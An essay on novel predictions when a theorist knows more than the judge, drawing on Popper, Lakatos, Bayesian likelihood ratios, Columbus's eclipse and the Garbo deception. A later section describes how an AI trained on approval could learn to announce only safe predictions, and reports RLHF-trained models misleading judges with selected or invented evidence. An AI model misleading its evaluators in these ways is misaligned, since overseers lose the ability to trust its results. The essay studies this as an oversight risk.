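# Novel predictions when the theorist knows more than the judge

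## What makes a prediction novel, and to whom?

In the philosophy of science, a novel prediction is a consequence of a theory that concerns a new fact, such as one that nobody had yet observed or one that the theorist did not rely on when she devised the theory. Scientists often give a theory extra credit when such a prediction comes true. In the standard example, the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered an essay on the wave theory of light in a French Academy competition in 1819. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot in the middle, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, and Fresnel won the prize. In the usual story, the spot turned physicists towards the wave theory, though Eric Barnes, who retells the story in *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008), warns of its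 shortcomings.

The theorist is the person or AI system that puts a theory forward and offers predictions for it. The judge is the person or group deciding how far to believe it. Neither Fresnel, the theorist, nor the Academy, the judge, knew of the bright spot beforehand, so it was new to both. When the theorist knows more than the judge, it matters to whom a prediction is new. The theorist can then offer predictions that she or it already expects to succeed, and they will surprise the judge whether or not the theory is true.

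### Popper's risky predictions

The demand that a theory take risks comes above all from Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled discussing Einstein's theory of gravitation, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's psychology with fellow students in Vienna in 1919. It came to bother him that the last three seemed able to explain any case. He once described to Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler easily explained it, though he had never seen the child. Freud's theory and Adler's could each explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save one.

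Einstein's theory was different because it could have failed. It implied that the sun's gravity bends light, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this only during an eclipse, by photographing the stars around the darkened sun and comparing them with a photograph of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did so in 1919 and found the displacement. The theory would have been refuted if the stars had not appeared displaced, which is what Popper thought everybody before Einstein would have expected. Popper concluded from such cases that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning that someone "unenlightened by the theory in question" would have expected an event incompatible with the theory.

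Popper did not think that surviving a risky test made a theory probable. He held that no evidence could do that. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes the opposite view on probability, arguing that evidence commonly raises or lowers rational confidence in a hypothesis without settling it, but agrees with Popper that risky predictions are valuable. The reason lies in a quantity that statisticians call the likelihood ratio (or, in this setting, the Bayes factor):

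likelihood ratio = (probability of the result if the theory is true) ÷ (probability of the result if the theory is false)

The bottom number of the ratio is the baseline probability. Multiplying the theory's odds before the result by this ratio gives its updated odds.

Suppose a botanist thinks that a certain root fungus is killing the oaks in a wood, and predicts that a sick oak, when dug up, will have the fungus in its roots. If she is right, the probability of finding it is 0.9. If she is wrong and the fungus is rare, the probability is 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. A forester who had given her theory one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, should move to odds of 9 to 4, about 69%, if the fungus is found. But if the fungus lives harmlessly in nine oaks out of ten, the baseline probability of finding it when she is wrong is 0.9, the ratio is 1, and finding it should not change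 the forester's estimate. In these terms, Popper's rule requires a low baseline probability, meaning that without the theory one should have expected something else.

### Lakatos's research programmes

Popper's rule suits a single theory put to a single test. Imre Lakatos thought that science seldom works that way, and in a paper in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a volume he edited with Alan Musgrave, he proposed appraising series of theories instead. He called a connected series a research programme. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. Around the core they build a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when an observation conflicts with the programme.

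His main illustration is Newton's programme, whose hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun. That model violated his own third law, so he let sun and planet revolve round their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave the bodies size, let them spin and wobble, and included the pull of the planets on one another. He made several of these changes before he worried much about the data, because he knew the early models were false and roughly how he would replace them.

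Later astronomers worked on the belt too. When the planets did not move quite as the theory required, they kept the law of gravitation and supposed that there was another planet. Martin Carrier's *On Novel Facts* (1988) uses the case to distinguish good repairs from bad ones. Neptune removed the discrepancy and also gave astronomers a new body whose motion they could predict and check.

Lakatos's criterion of progress depends on that difference. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts "some novel, hitherto unexpected fact", and empirically progressive if observation also bears out some of those predictions. A programme that is not progressive in both ways is degenerating. Lakatos wanted each step to predict something new, but required only that some of the predictions come true every now and then. The Bohr-Kramers-Slater theory of 1924, an early attempt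 at a quantum account of radiation, was theoretically but not empirically progressive, since experiment refuted all its new predictions.

Lakatos wrote in a footnote that a "new fact" must be improbable or even impossible "in the light of previous knowledge". If someone sees one white swan, concludes that all swans are white, and predicts that the next swan will be white, Lakatos would not call this progress. He also saw that his definitions let a theorist tack an unrelated claim on to her theory and count it as new content when it proves true. To prevent this, he thought, one would have to require a closer connection between the addition and the rest of the theory than mere conjunction, and he conceded that this brings in a kind of simplicity requirement. This loophole would be especially useful to a theorist who knows true facts that others don't.

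### Four accounts of novelty

Lakatos's criterion relied heavily on the word "novel", and his followers and critics argued about its meaning for the next two decades. Their definitions fall into four main groups, which also differ in whose knowledge they refer to.

The oldest criterion is temporal. A fact is novel for a theory if, when the theorist constructed the theory, the scientific community did not know the fact to be true or expected it to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) attributes this condition to both Popper and Lakatos. Some of the most admired successes in physics fail this test. Astronomers knew Kepler's laws before Newton derived them, and they knew that Mercury's orbit slowly turns, by a little more than Newton's theory allowed, before Einstein explained the excess. Lakatos sometimes tried to count such cases as novel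 by treating a new explanation of an old fact as if the fact itself were new. Elie Zahar objected in 1973 that this would make nearly every fact novel, because a new theory changes the meaning of its terms and so redescribes almost every fact it covers.

Zahar proposed judging novelty by how the theorist arrived at the theory. In the version that has lasted, called use-novelty, a fact is novel for a theory if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, whether or not she knew about it. On this view, Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory because he did not use it to construct the theory. John Worrall's slogan was that "one can't use the same fact twice", once to build a theory and again to support it.

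At first this made novelty depend on the theorist's private history, which is hard to recover. Carrier's example is Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion. Some historians trace it to the fizzing of gases out of solids, others to the gain in weight when metals burn, and others to puzzles about acids or burning diamonds. Each story removes a different fact from the evidence for the theory. For example, the gas that metal ores give off on heating can support the theory if Lavoisier began with weight, but not if he began with the fizzing. Zahar and Worrall later tried to remove the psychology. On Worrall's developed view, novelty depends on whether scientists needed the data to settle some open detail of the theory, such as the value of a free parameter, and one can tell this from the theory and the data. Worrall's *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014) denies that it matters whether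 the theory or the evidence came first. His version of use-novelty therefore doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

Because it is so hard to find out which facts a theorist used, Michael Gardner proposed in 1982 to ask which facts she knew. He counted a fact as novel if it was "not known to the person who constructed the theory", whether or not anyone else knew it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, a theorist's ignorance of a fact is conclusive evidence that she did not build it into the theory.

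Carrier raises two objections to this. First, if two scientists reached the same hypothesis from the same evidence, the one who knew less would get more credit. Second, contemporaries must usually take the theorist's word for what she knew. Gardner had answered that a scientist's professional ethos keeps her from feigning ignorance just as it keeps her from inventing data. Carrier thinks the comparison fails, because other people can repeat an experiment but have no similar way to check what someone knew.

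In 1974, Musgrave counted a prediction as novel if it does not follow from the best rival theory available. Mercury's orbit was therefore novel for Einstein, because Newtonian mechanics did not yield it. On this account, novelty depends on the theories available to the community, not on the date of the observation or the theorist's biography. Worrall objected to this account too. If neither of two rivals explains some fact, the supporters of either can simply add the fact to their theory, and whoever does so first gets the credit. To avoid this, Carrier requires that the theory explain at least one further, independent fact that the rival gets wrong or does not address.

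### When the theorist and the judge know different things

These accounts suit cases where theorists and their judges have the same knowledge. Popper's test depends on what "we" should have expected, and he could put it that way because he thought everyone had expected the same thing about starlight. (He qualified this slightly in a footnote: classical physics yields about half of Einstein's effect if one assumes a ballistic theory of light, on which light consists of projectiles.) Lakatos's standard is previous knowledge and Musgrave's is the best available rival theory, both of which the theorist and the judge share. Gardner does consider the individual theorist, but he relies on her honesty.

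Barnes opens his book with a person who has no financial expertise, inherits a small fortune and must choose between two advisers. Both can explain how prices moved over the past five years, but only one gave the explanation before the five years began. Barnes is interested in the timing and makes no use of the client's ignorance, but it could matter too. An adviser might fill five years of forecasts with movements that any professional would foresee, such as the dip in a share's price on the day when new buyers lose their claim to the next dividend. The client would be impressed but would learn almost nothing about the adviser's theory of markets.

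It helps, then, to ask separately what each party knows. There are four cases.

| Does the theorist know the result? | Does the judge know it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Einstein explains the turning of Mercury's orbit to physicists who, like him, have long known of it. |
| No | No | Fresnel's theory implies a bright spot that neither he nor the Academy has heard of. |
| No | Yes | An astronomer who has tracked a comet, and published nothing, asks a theorist to calculate its path. |
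| Yes | No | A botanist who knows that nearly every oak carries a fungus predicts to a forester, who does not know this, that the sick oaks will have it. |

The last row is the difficult case. The forester, who thinks the fungus is rare, calculates a likelihood ratio of 9, but given what the botanist knows, the ratio is 1. They have the same theory and the same dug-up tree, but their ratios differ because the baseline probability depends on what each knows about oaks.

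This prediction counts as novel on most accounts. If the botanist has published nothing about the fungus, it is absent from the common record, so the result can count as new on both the temporal account and Musgrave's. It may also be use-novel. She could have arrived at her theory for other reasons and only afterwards searched what she knows about oaks for a consequence that would impress a forester. She would then have used that knowledge to choose the prediction but not to build the theory. Even Gardner's account, taken literally, does not exclude the prediction, because she has never seen the roots of this particular tree, though she knows something more general that makes the result nearly certain.

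When the theorist knows more than the judge, we therefore need two notions of novelty. A result is novel to the judge if he did not know or expect it before the theory predicted it. It is novel to the theorist if she did not know it and could not confidently have foreseen it without the theory. Fresnel's spot was novel in both senses, while the fungus is novel only to the forester.

AI systems are beginning to occupy the botanist's position, and whether the old vocabulary applies to them depends on what they produce. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) starts from Roger White's 2003 distinction between prediction and accommodation (fitting a theory to facts already in hand). White drew the distinction for scientific theories, and the paper finds that it needs adapting because a machine-learning model is not obviously a theory. A system that writes out theories in words avoids that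 difficulty because it supplies a theory and a list of predictions, as a human theorist would.

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a system that generates theories from the scientific literature. The researchers had about five predictions generated for each law the system proposed, along with criteria for what would support or contradict each prediction, and then looked for evidence in recently published papers. Among the laws that these papers could test, the evidence supported 61% of the predictions from theories that drew on the literature, compared with 34% for theories that the underlying language model produced from its training alone.

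A system that can draw on a field's papers in bulk may well have covered more of them than the person reading its output. That reader would want to know how many of the results in the 61% a well-read specialist would have expected without the theory, because those expectations set the baseline probability. Riskier predictions may also be harder to check. When the researchers prompted the system for novelty, the results suggested that it gave more uncommon or speculative predictions, which recent papers had tested less often.

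## How can a false theory collect successful predictions?

A botanist who knows that nearly every oak carries a fungus can predict its presence and surprise a forester who doesn't know this, even if her theory about what is killing the oaks is false. A theorist who knows more than the judge can produce such successes in two ways. She can build a theory around facts the judge doesn't know, so that it is certain to get them right, or she can take an existing theory and announce only the consequences she expects to hold. She doesn't have to say anything false about any result in either case.

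### Building a theory around facts the judge does not know

Suppose ten old oaks stand beside a path, and the only way to tell which are rotten inside is to bore into the trunks. A botanist has bored all ten, and a forester has bored none. The botanist tells the forester that an underground stream is carrying poison from an old tannery, and she draws its winding course on his map. It runs under the four oaks she knows are rotten. She predicts that he will find rot in those four and sound wood in the other six, and he does.

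Before he bored the trees, the forester gave the story of the poisoned stream one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4. He supposed that the botanist had taken the stream's course from some old survey. If there is no stream, he thinks, each oak is as likely to be rotten as sound, so the chance of ten correct predictions is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. The likelihood ratio of 1,024 raises his odds to 256 to 1, so he is now 99.6% sure that she is right.

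In fact she drew the stream's course after boring into the trees. If other oaks had been rotten, she would have drawn the stream under those and still scored ten out of ten. Her perfect score was therefore certain whether or not there is a stream. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the forester should still give the stream one chance in five.

He mistakenly gave one particular course the 20% credibility that belonged to the general idea of a stream. There are 1,024 possible patterns of rotten and sound trees, and she had a course ready for each. If he had spread his 20% evenly over those courses, each would have started at about 0.02%. Boring the trees would then have ruled out all the courses but one and raised that one to 20%, the same credibility the idea of a stream started with.

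Worrall's version of use-novelty gives the right verdict here. The theory left the course open and the botanist used the trees to settle it, so the trees cannot support the theory. But the forester can apply that rule only if he knows that the course was still open when she looked at the trees. He hasn't been careless, since the result was new to him, she stated it in advance, and he checked it himself.

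If a theory posits a stream that bends under exactly the right trees, the stream may look suspicious, and a judge can hold that against the theory, much as Lakatos wanted to exclude claims that a theorist merely tacks on. This protection weakens as the theorist's advantage grows, because someone who knows many private facts and can think of many theories is more likely to find one that covers some of those facts and still looks natural.

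### Announcing only the safe consequences

The other method is to report only the theory's successful predictions. She does not have to shape the theory at all, because false theories usually have some true consequences. The theory that whales are fish correctly predicts that they live in water, have fins and cannot walk, but it also predicts that they breathe through gills, which they do not. Someone could persuade a listener who has never heard of whales that they are fish by leaving out the prediction about gills.

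The effect on a judge can be very large. Suppose a false theory has 20 checkable consequences, of which 12 are true and eight are false. The theorist knows which are which and predicts only five of the true ones, so all five predictions succeed. Three judges, Ada, Ben and Clara, each gave the theory a probability of 1% beforehand, or odds of 1 to 99. They agree that if the theory is true, all 20 consequences are true, so the five successes had a probability of 1. They disagree about how likely the successes were if the theory is false.

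| Judge | What the judge assumes about the five predictions | Probability of five successes if the theory is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Each had a 1 in 10 chance of coming true anyway | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Ben | They are a random draw from 20 consequences, 12 of which hold | 792 in 15,504, about 5.1% | about 19.6 | about 16.5% |
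| Clara | The theorist picked five that she knew would hold | 1 | 1 | 1% |

Ada multiplies together five chances of one in ten, which moves her odds on the theory from 1:99 to about 1,010:1. One in ten may be a sensible estimate for someone who knows as little about the subject as she does. But the results hold for reasons that have nothing to do with the theory, and she doesn't know those reasons.

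Unlike Ada, Ben has somehow learned that a false theory of this kind would get 12 results out of 20 right. There are 15,504 ways to choose five consequences out of 20, and 792 of them contain only successes. If the theorist had drawn her five at random, she would have hit at least one of the eight failures about 95% of the time, which is why choosing tests at random is attractive. Ben's arithmetic is right, but he wrongly assumes that she chose at random.

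Clara knows that the theorist would have come to her with five successes whether the theory was true or false. The successes are therefore not evidence for or against the theory, and she stays at 1%.

Clara's answer depends on the strong assumptions that the theorist knows all 20 outcomes without error, that she always picks successes, and that her choice of this theory over others carries no information about whether it is true. If she sometimes errs, the successes are weak evidence for the theory. Suppose that, if the theory is false, each of her five picks has an independent 10% chance of failing. The probability of five successes is then 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so Clara should raise her probability that the theory is true from 1% to about 1.7%.

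Adding more predictions would not help Ada. The theorist could announce all 12 that hold, which would raise Ada's likelihood ratio from a hundred thousand to a trillion and leave Clara's at 1. The theorist would not have to include a failure until the thirteenth prediction. Ada needs a result that the theorist did not choose. Fresnel's judges got one because Poisson understood the theory well enough to derive the bright spot, a consequence that Fresnel had not offered. A judge who cannot follow a theory that far has to rely on the predictions the theorist gives her.

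### Columbus and the eclipse of 1504

In 1503, on his fourth voyage, Christopher Columbus had to beach his last two ships on Jamaica because worms had eaten through the hulls. One of his men, Diego Méndez, described what followed in his will of 1536, which Project Gutenberg carries in English translation. Méndez went from village to village arranging for the islanders, the Taíno, to supply the Spaniards with food in exchange for beads, combs, knives and fish-hooks. Then he crossed to Hispaniola in a canoe to find a rescue ship. After he left, the islanders stopped bringing food. Columbus called their chiefs together and told them that he had come by God's command, and that God was angry with them and would show his anger in the sky that night. The moon went dark, and the frightened chiefs promised to bring food, which they did until the rescue ship came.

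Columbus knew from an almanac that the eclipse was coming. Science News' *Eclipse Saved Columbus* says he used the tables of the German astronomer Regiomontanus, which gave each eclipse's date, duration and timing to the hour. Other accounts credit Abraham Zacuto's almanac. Columbus built his claim about God around an event that he expected and his listeners, it seems, did not.

A total lunar eclipse is visible from any one place about once every two and a half years, so the chance of one on a random night is about 1 in 900. A listener who knew only this, and who gave Columbus's claim a 1% chance, could reasonably have raised that to about 90% when the moon darkened. For Columbus, the eclipse was close to certain whether or not God was angry, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. The eclipse was evidence for the astronomy behind the almanac, but he didn't tell the chiefs about the astronomy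 and presented the successful prediction as evidence of God's anger.

The story deserves some caution because Méndez was not on Jamaica that night. He dictated his account 32 years later, in a document in which he also claimed unpaid rewards from Columbus's heirs. Retellings also add detail, such as Washington Irving's nineteenth-century *The life and voyages of Christopher Colombus. Volume 2*, in which some of the listeners laughed at the warning until the shadow reached the moon. The Conversation's *The ghost has taken the spirit of the moon*, about eclipse prediction in the Torres Strait, says that the tale has shaped ideas about Indigenous astronomy and that the real story is much more complex. The Taíno had presumably seen eclipses before but, if the Spanish accounts are right, did not know the date of this one.

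### Garbo's late but accurate reports

Columbus needed one success, whereas the British Security Service, MI5, spent about two years building up a record of successes for Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo and the Germans took for their own spy. He had begun as a fraud working alone. The Germans sent him to Britain, but he went to Lisbon instead and wrote reports about Britain using a tourist guide, railway timetables and newsreels. MI5 brought him to London in 1942, and by the end he appeared to run a large spy ring. MI5's *Agent GARBO* quotes his case officer, Tomás Harris, who wrote in 1946 that the network's 27 members were entirely invented.

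MI5 had to send true reports to keep the Germans believing in its invented spies. It had plenty of true information, which it sent late to avoid helping the enemy. Before the Allied landings in French North Africa in November 1942, Pujol wrote accurate letters about the invasion, and MI5 arranged for the post to delay them. According to Spartacus Educational's *Juan Pujol (GARBO)*, they reached his German case officer on 7 November, a few hours before the landings. The Germans regretted the delay and praised the reports.

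MI5 repeated the method for the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944. NZPA-AP's *Double agent honoured by both sides*, a news report of 1985, describes a plan to let Pujol reveal the invasion three and a half hours before the troops reached the beaches, too late for the Germans to reorganise. The German radio operator did not make contact until after the landings had begun, so Pujol added details that were no longer secret to the message and scolded the Germans for their inefficiency. The delay probably made him look even better.

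MI5 then used Pujol's credibility to promote a false theory. On 9 June he told the Germans that Normandy was, in the words that The Local quotes, "a large scale diversionary operation" and that the main attack would fall on the Pas de Calais, further along the coast. As evidence, he pointed out that a large American army group in south-east England had taken no part in the Normandy landings. He could safely say this because the army group did not exist. A German officer who looked for its divisions in Normandy would have found none, as the theory of a second invasion implied. The German high command kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions waiting in the Pas de Calais through July and August. Pujol's message was not the only cause, since the Allies also used dummy tanks and false radio traffic, but Thames & Hudson's *Garbo* calls it a critical intervention.

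The accurate letter about North Africa was strong evidence that Pujol was not a lone fraud inventing his reports. It was poor evidence that he was loyal to Germany, because a spy under British control would have known the plans too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a German officer gave a 50% chance that Pujol was a genuine spy, 45% that he was a lone fraud and 5% that the British controlled him. A genuine spy would produce such a letter with probability 0.2, a lone fraud with probability 0.001, and a controlled spy, whose masters wanted to build him up, with probability 0.8.

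After the letter, the probability that Pujol was a lone fraud falls to about 0.3%, and the probability that he was genuine rises to about 71%. The probability that the British controlled him rises proportionally much more, from 5% to about 28%. An officer who never considered British control would have been more than 99% sure that Pujol was genuine. How much a successful prediction should count depends on the ways the theory might be false, and the most likely way may be one the judge has not considered.

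The lateness of Pujol's accurate reports was also a clue, because he was right when the Germans could no longer use the information and wrong when a great deal depended on it. His silences could have given him away too, so he had to explain them. When his invented agent in Liverpool should have noticed a major fleet movement, Pujol reported that the man had fallen ill, and MI5 later placed an obituary in the local newspaper. A theorist who announces only safe predictions leaves similar gaps, and may give the judge a good reason for each one.

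### The stock-tip fraud

Statisticians like to teach with the example of a swindler who sends out tips about a share without knowing how its price will move. He writes to 6,400 people, telling half that the share will rise next week and half that it will fall. The following week he writes only to the 3,200 who received the correct tip, and again splits them in half. After six weeks of this, 100 people have seen him make six correct predictions in a row, and he asks them for money.

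One of those 100 might reason that a guesser has a 1 in 64 chance of making six correct calls. If she first thought there was a 1% chance that the tipster had a reliable method, she would now put it at about 39%. Like Ada, she has mistaken a selected set of successes for an ordinary one, though the tipster picked the audience for his successes and Ada's theorist picked the predictions.

The differences matter for detecting the fraud. The swindler has sent thousands of wrong predictions to other people. If the recipients compared letters, or if he had to enter every tip in a public register before the week began, the trick would fail. His prediction for the seventh week is also no more likely to be right than a guess, so a victim who waits before paying will probably see him fail soon.

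Registers and shared records reveal wrong guesses that someone has hidden, but a theorist who already knows the outcomes has no wrong guesses to hide. They would not expose Columbus, because every islander heard the same warning and it came true for all of them. A public register would not catch Ada's theorist either. The theorist would enter five predictions beforehand, get all five right, and could continue until she ran out of safe consequences to predict.

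### Why nobody has to intend it

Columbus and MI5 meant to deceive. A theorist can produce the same pattern without meaning to, by learning which predictions her audience likes. An AI system can acquire this habit too if its developers train it on people's approval.

A common way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that the second predicts higher ratings for its answers. Developers can apply the same pressure without training by producing several versions of a system and keeping the one whose answers people prefer.

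Suppose an AI proposes theories like the one with 20 consequences, 99% of its theories are false, and people approve a theory when all five of its announced predictions come true. If the AI announces five consequences at random, it wins approval for every true theory and about 5% of the false ones, or about 6% of all its theories. If it announces the five it rates most probable, and its ratings are good, it wins approval every time. Training on approval will therefore strongly favour announcing the most probable consequences.

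In this example, choosing safely earns more reward only by making false theories look true, because a true theory passes either way. The AI need only have learned from its reading which results tend to occur, and from its training that predicting them wins approval. It doesn't need to intend to mislead anyone or to represent what the judge doesn't know. Developers could reward something else, such as accurate probabilities under a proper scoring rule, but then they would no longer be training on approval.

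This could arise naturally with the theory-generating system in the previous section. Tuning it to raise the share of its predictions that recent papers support would reward both better theories and safer predictions, and safer predictions are probably easier to produce.

Experiments with human judges show that approval can reward persuasiveness instead of accuracy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human-feedback methods to train language models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false-positive rate, or how often they accepted wrong answers as right, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

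Some of the wrong programs worked much like the theorist's list of five. They were partly incorrect but passed every test the judges thought to write. In the question task, the trained models defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing supporting evidence. Wen and colleagues had not told the models to mislead anyone. The judges had little time and the models are now old, so the effect may differ in size for an expert group that spends weeks on a theory proposed by a current system. The experiment also concerned answers and programs, not scientific theories.

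*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) gives more recent evidence that pursuing perceived success can lower actual success. In its 2,301 simulations of scientific communities, artificial scientists collect data from an invented world, fit theories to the data and copy parts of one another's theories. Each theory is a small neural network. Its perceived success is how well it fits the data the scientists have collected, and its actual success is how well it describes the invented world, which only the researchers can see.

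The scientists overrated their theories even when they did not copy from anyone, and they did so more as their world became more complex. A preference for copying theories that looked successful made them overrate their theories even more. This preference improved the worst theories, but the best theories became clearly worse as it grew stronger, apparently because the scientists converged on a few favourites and stopped exploring alternatives.

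Louis and Dubova then had an optimisation program adjust four features of the community solely to raise perceived success. These features included how strongly the scientists preferred successful-looking theories and how complex a theory could be. The program settled on a strong preference for apparent success and on the most complex theories allowed, which have the most room to fit accidental features of the data. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities were at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success. The program therefore misled the scientists about how successful their theories were, although it was not designed to do so.

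This bears only indirectly on how people credit displayed success. The simulation contains no human judges, and none of its scientists knows more than the others. Their successes also come from fitting data they already have, so fresh data would expose many of the bad theories, and someone judging a human rival's theory would ask for such data. When the theorist knows more than the judge, that may not be enough, because the theorist may have already seen the data that are new to the judge, or be able to predict them easily.

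## Why should it matter what the theorist already knew?

In *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate about prediction, Douglas and Magnus imagine three scientists. One draws a new prediction from her theory, tests it and succeeds. Another collects evidence and then changes her theory to fit it. The third secretly collects evidence, fits her theory to it, and then announces as a prediction that this evidence will turn up, which it does. She has deceived people, but it isn't obvious whether her lie affects how well the evidence supports her theory. Predictivists think it does, because they hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theorist fitted the theory to it. Their opponents think she lied about something incidental and the evidence supports all three theories equally.

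The theorists of the previous section, who knew which oaks were rotten or which 12 consequences were true, resemble the scientist with the secret data. If the opponents of predictivism are right, a judge seems to have no reason to discount the theorists' successes because of what they knew.

### A theory implies what it implies

The case for ignoring what the theorist knew starts from the logical point that a theory implies some results and rules out others, whoever thought of it and whatever she knew. Suppose two botanists independently make the same claim about the fungi in a wood, one before digging up any roots and the other afterwards. If the same roots supported one botanist's claim more than the other's, the support would depend on facts about the botanists that seem to have no bearing on the fungi.

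The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not much impress scientific thinkers. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believed in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, while a hypothesis made up to fit the data may have nothing else in its favour. The hypothesis proposed in advance is then better supported, but only because of that other reason. In 1997 Jarrett Leplin wrote that he could not see how the theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions,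 or whatever" could do much to settle the standing of her theory.

Some predictivists answered that facts used to build a theory had no chance of refuting it and so cannot support it. Colin Howson and Robin Collins thought this confused, because the experiment could have come out differently, and a theory, once stated, either agrees with the result or does not. In Howson's counterexample, someone draws a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as in her sample. She built the hypothesis from the data, and the data support it very well.

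Deborah Mayo identified the ambiguity in the predictivists' argument. If a teacher works out the average of her class's exam scores, her figure is bound to fit the scores, whatever they are, but it would not fit them if it were false. A good fit fails to support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis was bound to fit whether or not it was true, as the botanist's hypothesis of an underground stream was.

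### Worrall's test and what it misses

Worrall agrees that timing and motives are irrelevant, but he thinks fitted theories have a flaw that can be found in the theories themselves. He separates a theory's core from its free parameters, the details that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light, for example, is that light is a wave, and the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp is a free parameter. If a physicist shines that light through two slits, she can calculate its wavelength from the resulting pattern of bright and dark fringes. The fringes then support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only if she has some independent reason to think light is a wave, and they don't support the wave theory itself.

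Other results follow from the core, such as Poisson's bright spot and the way planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. If the earth and the planets go round the sun, we watch from a moving earth that periodically passes other planets, so we should expect to see this backward motion. Ptolemy's followers, who believed the earth was still, had to add adjustable circles to get the same effect. On Worrall's view, the backward motion therefore gave Copernicus's theory unconditional support, although astronomers had known about it for centuries.

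Howson used probability to make a similar point. Suppose two rival frameworks start out equally probable. One predicts a result outright, and the other can match it only by fixing a free parameter. The fitted version is one of many possible versions, so it cannot have started out more probable than its framework as a whole. The first framework and the fitted version both imply the result, so observing it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the first framework remains at least as probable. Any apparent bonus for prediction therefore comes from the fitted version's lower starting probability. Each possible course of the poisoned stream had the same disadvantage.

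Worrall's criterion handles the stream example but not the whale example. The theory that whales are fish implies, without any adjustment, that they live in water and have fins, so these facts count as unconditional support for it. The theory also wrongly implies that whales have gills, but the listener never heard about the gills. Worrall's criterion would lead him to reject the theory if he applied it to everything the theory implies, but he can apply it only to the consequences he knows about, which the theorist chose.

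The logical objection holds for a judge who can derive all of a theory's consequences and look up all the results, because such a judge would not need to consider the theorist. Douglas and Magnus reply that scientists are never in this position, because nobody articulates a theory perfectly or sees everything that follows from it.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reached a compatible conclusion in 2004 with two imaginary scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny bases her theory on part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before she proposes hers. If the judge can compare the theories directly, by how well they fit and how many adjustable parameters they have, it makes no difference who predicted what. If he can't, Penny's success is a reason to prefer her theory, since Annie may have fitted hers to random errors in the data.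 Philosophers call the view that successful prediction matters because it is a sign of some other merit weak predictivism. Most critics of predictivism can accept this view.

### Success as evidence of a reliable method

Maher (1988) directly answers the argument from logic in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. The relation between a hypothesis and a result may be fixed, but the judge can also learn that the theorist predicted the result. If that fact is relevant, it belongs in the judge's evidence.

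Maher's example is a coin that someone tosses 99 times, producing an apparently random sequence. One subject watches, reads back the 99 results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another subject writes down 100 results before the first toss, ending with heads, and the first 99 prove correct. People whom Maher asked gave heads on the hundredth toss a probability of about one half in the first case and nearly one in the second. Both subjects assert the same 100 results, and the same 99 tosses support them. But the subject who predicted the tosses probably has some reliable way of foreseeing them, while the one who watched has given no evidence of having one.

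In the simplest version of his proof, Maher supposes that a method of producing hypotheses is either completely reliable or no better than chance. Let R be the proposition that it is reliable, E the evidence and H the hypothesis. The proof has two steps:

P(R | the method produced H, E is true, E was predicted) > P(R | the method produced H, E is true, E was known)

P(H) = P(R) + d × (1 − P(R))

In the second line, the probabilities are those the judge holds after learning E, and d is the chance that H is true if the method is merely random, which is one half for the hundredth toss. Since d is less than 1, anything that raises P(R) also raises P(H). Suppose the judge initially thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the subject could foresee coin tosses. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10^29 attempts, so after the successful predictions the judge should be practically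 certain that she can foresee them. For the subject who watched the tosses, P(R) is still one in a billion, so the prediction for the next toss still has about a one-half chance of being right.

Maher thinks this explains why chemists came to trust Dmitri Mendeleev. His periodic table of 1871 arranged 62 known elements and left gaps, and he described in detail three unknown elements that should fill them. Chemists were sceptical, and some had thought it hopeless to look for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands presented one in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried alphabetical order. After chemists discovered two of Mendeleev's predicted elements, gallium and scandium, they expected to find the third. Maher argues that going from 62 elements to 64 hardly adds to the evidence, so the discoveries must have changed chemists' opinion of Mendeleev's method. Historians still dispute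 how much the predictions mattered compared with the table's success in ordering elements that chemists already knew.

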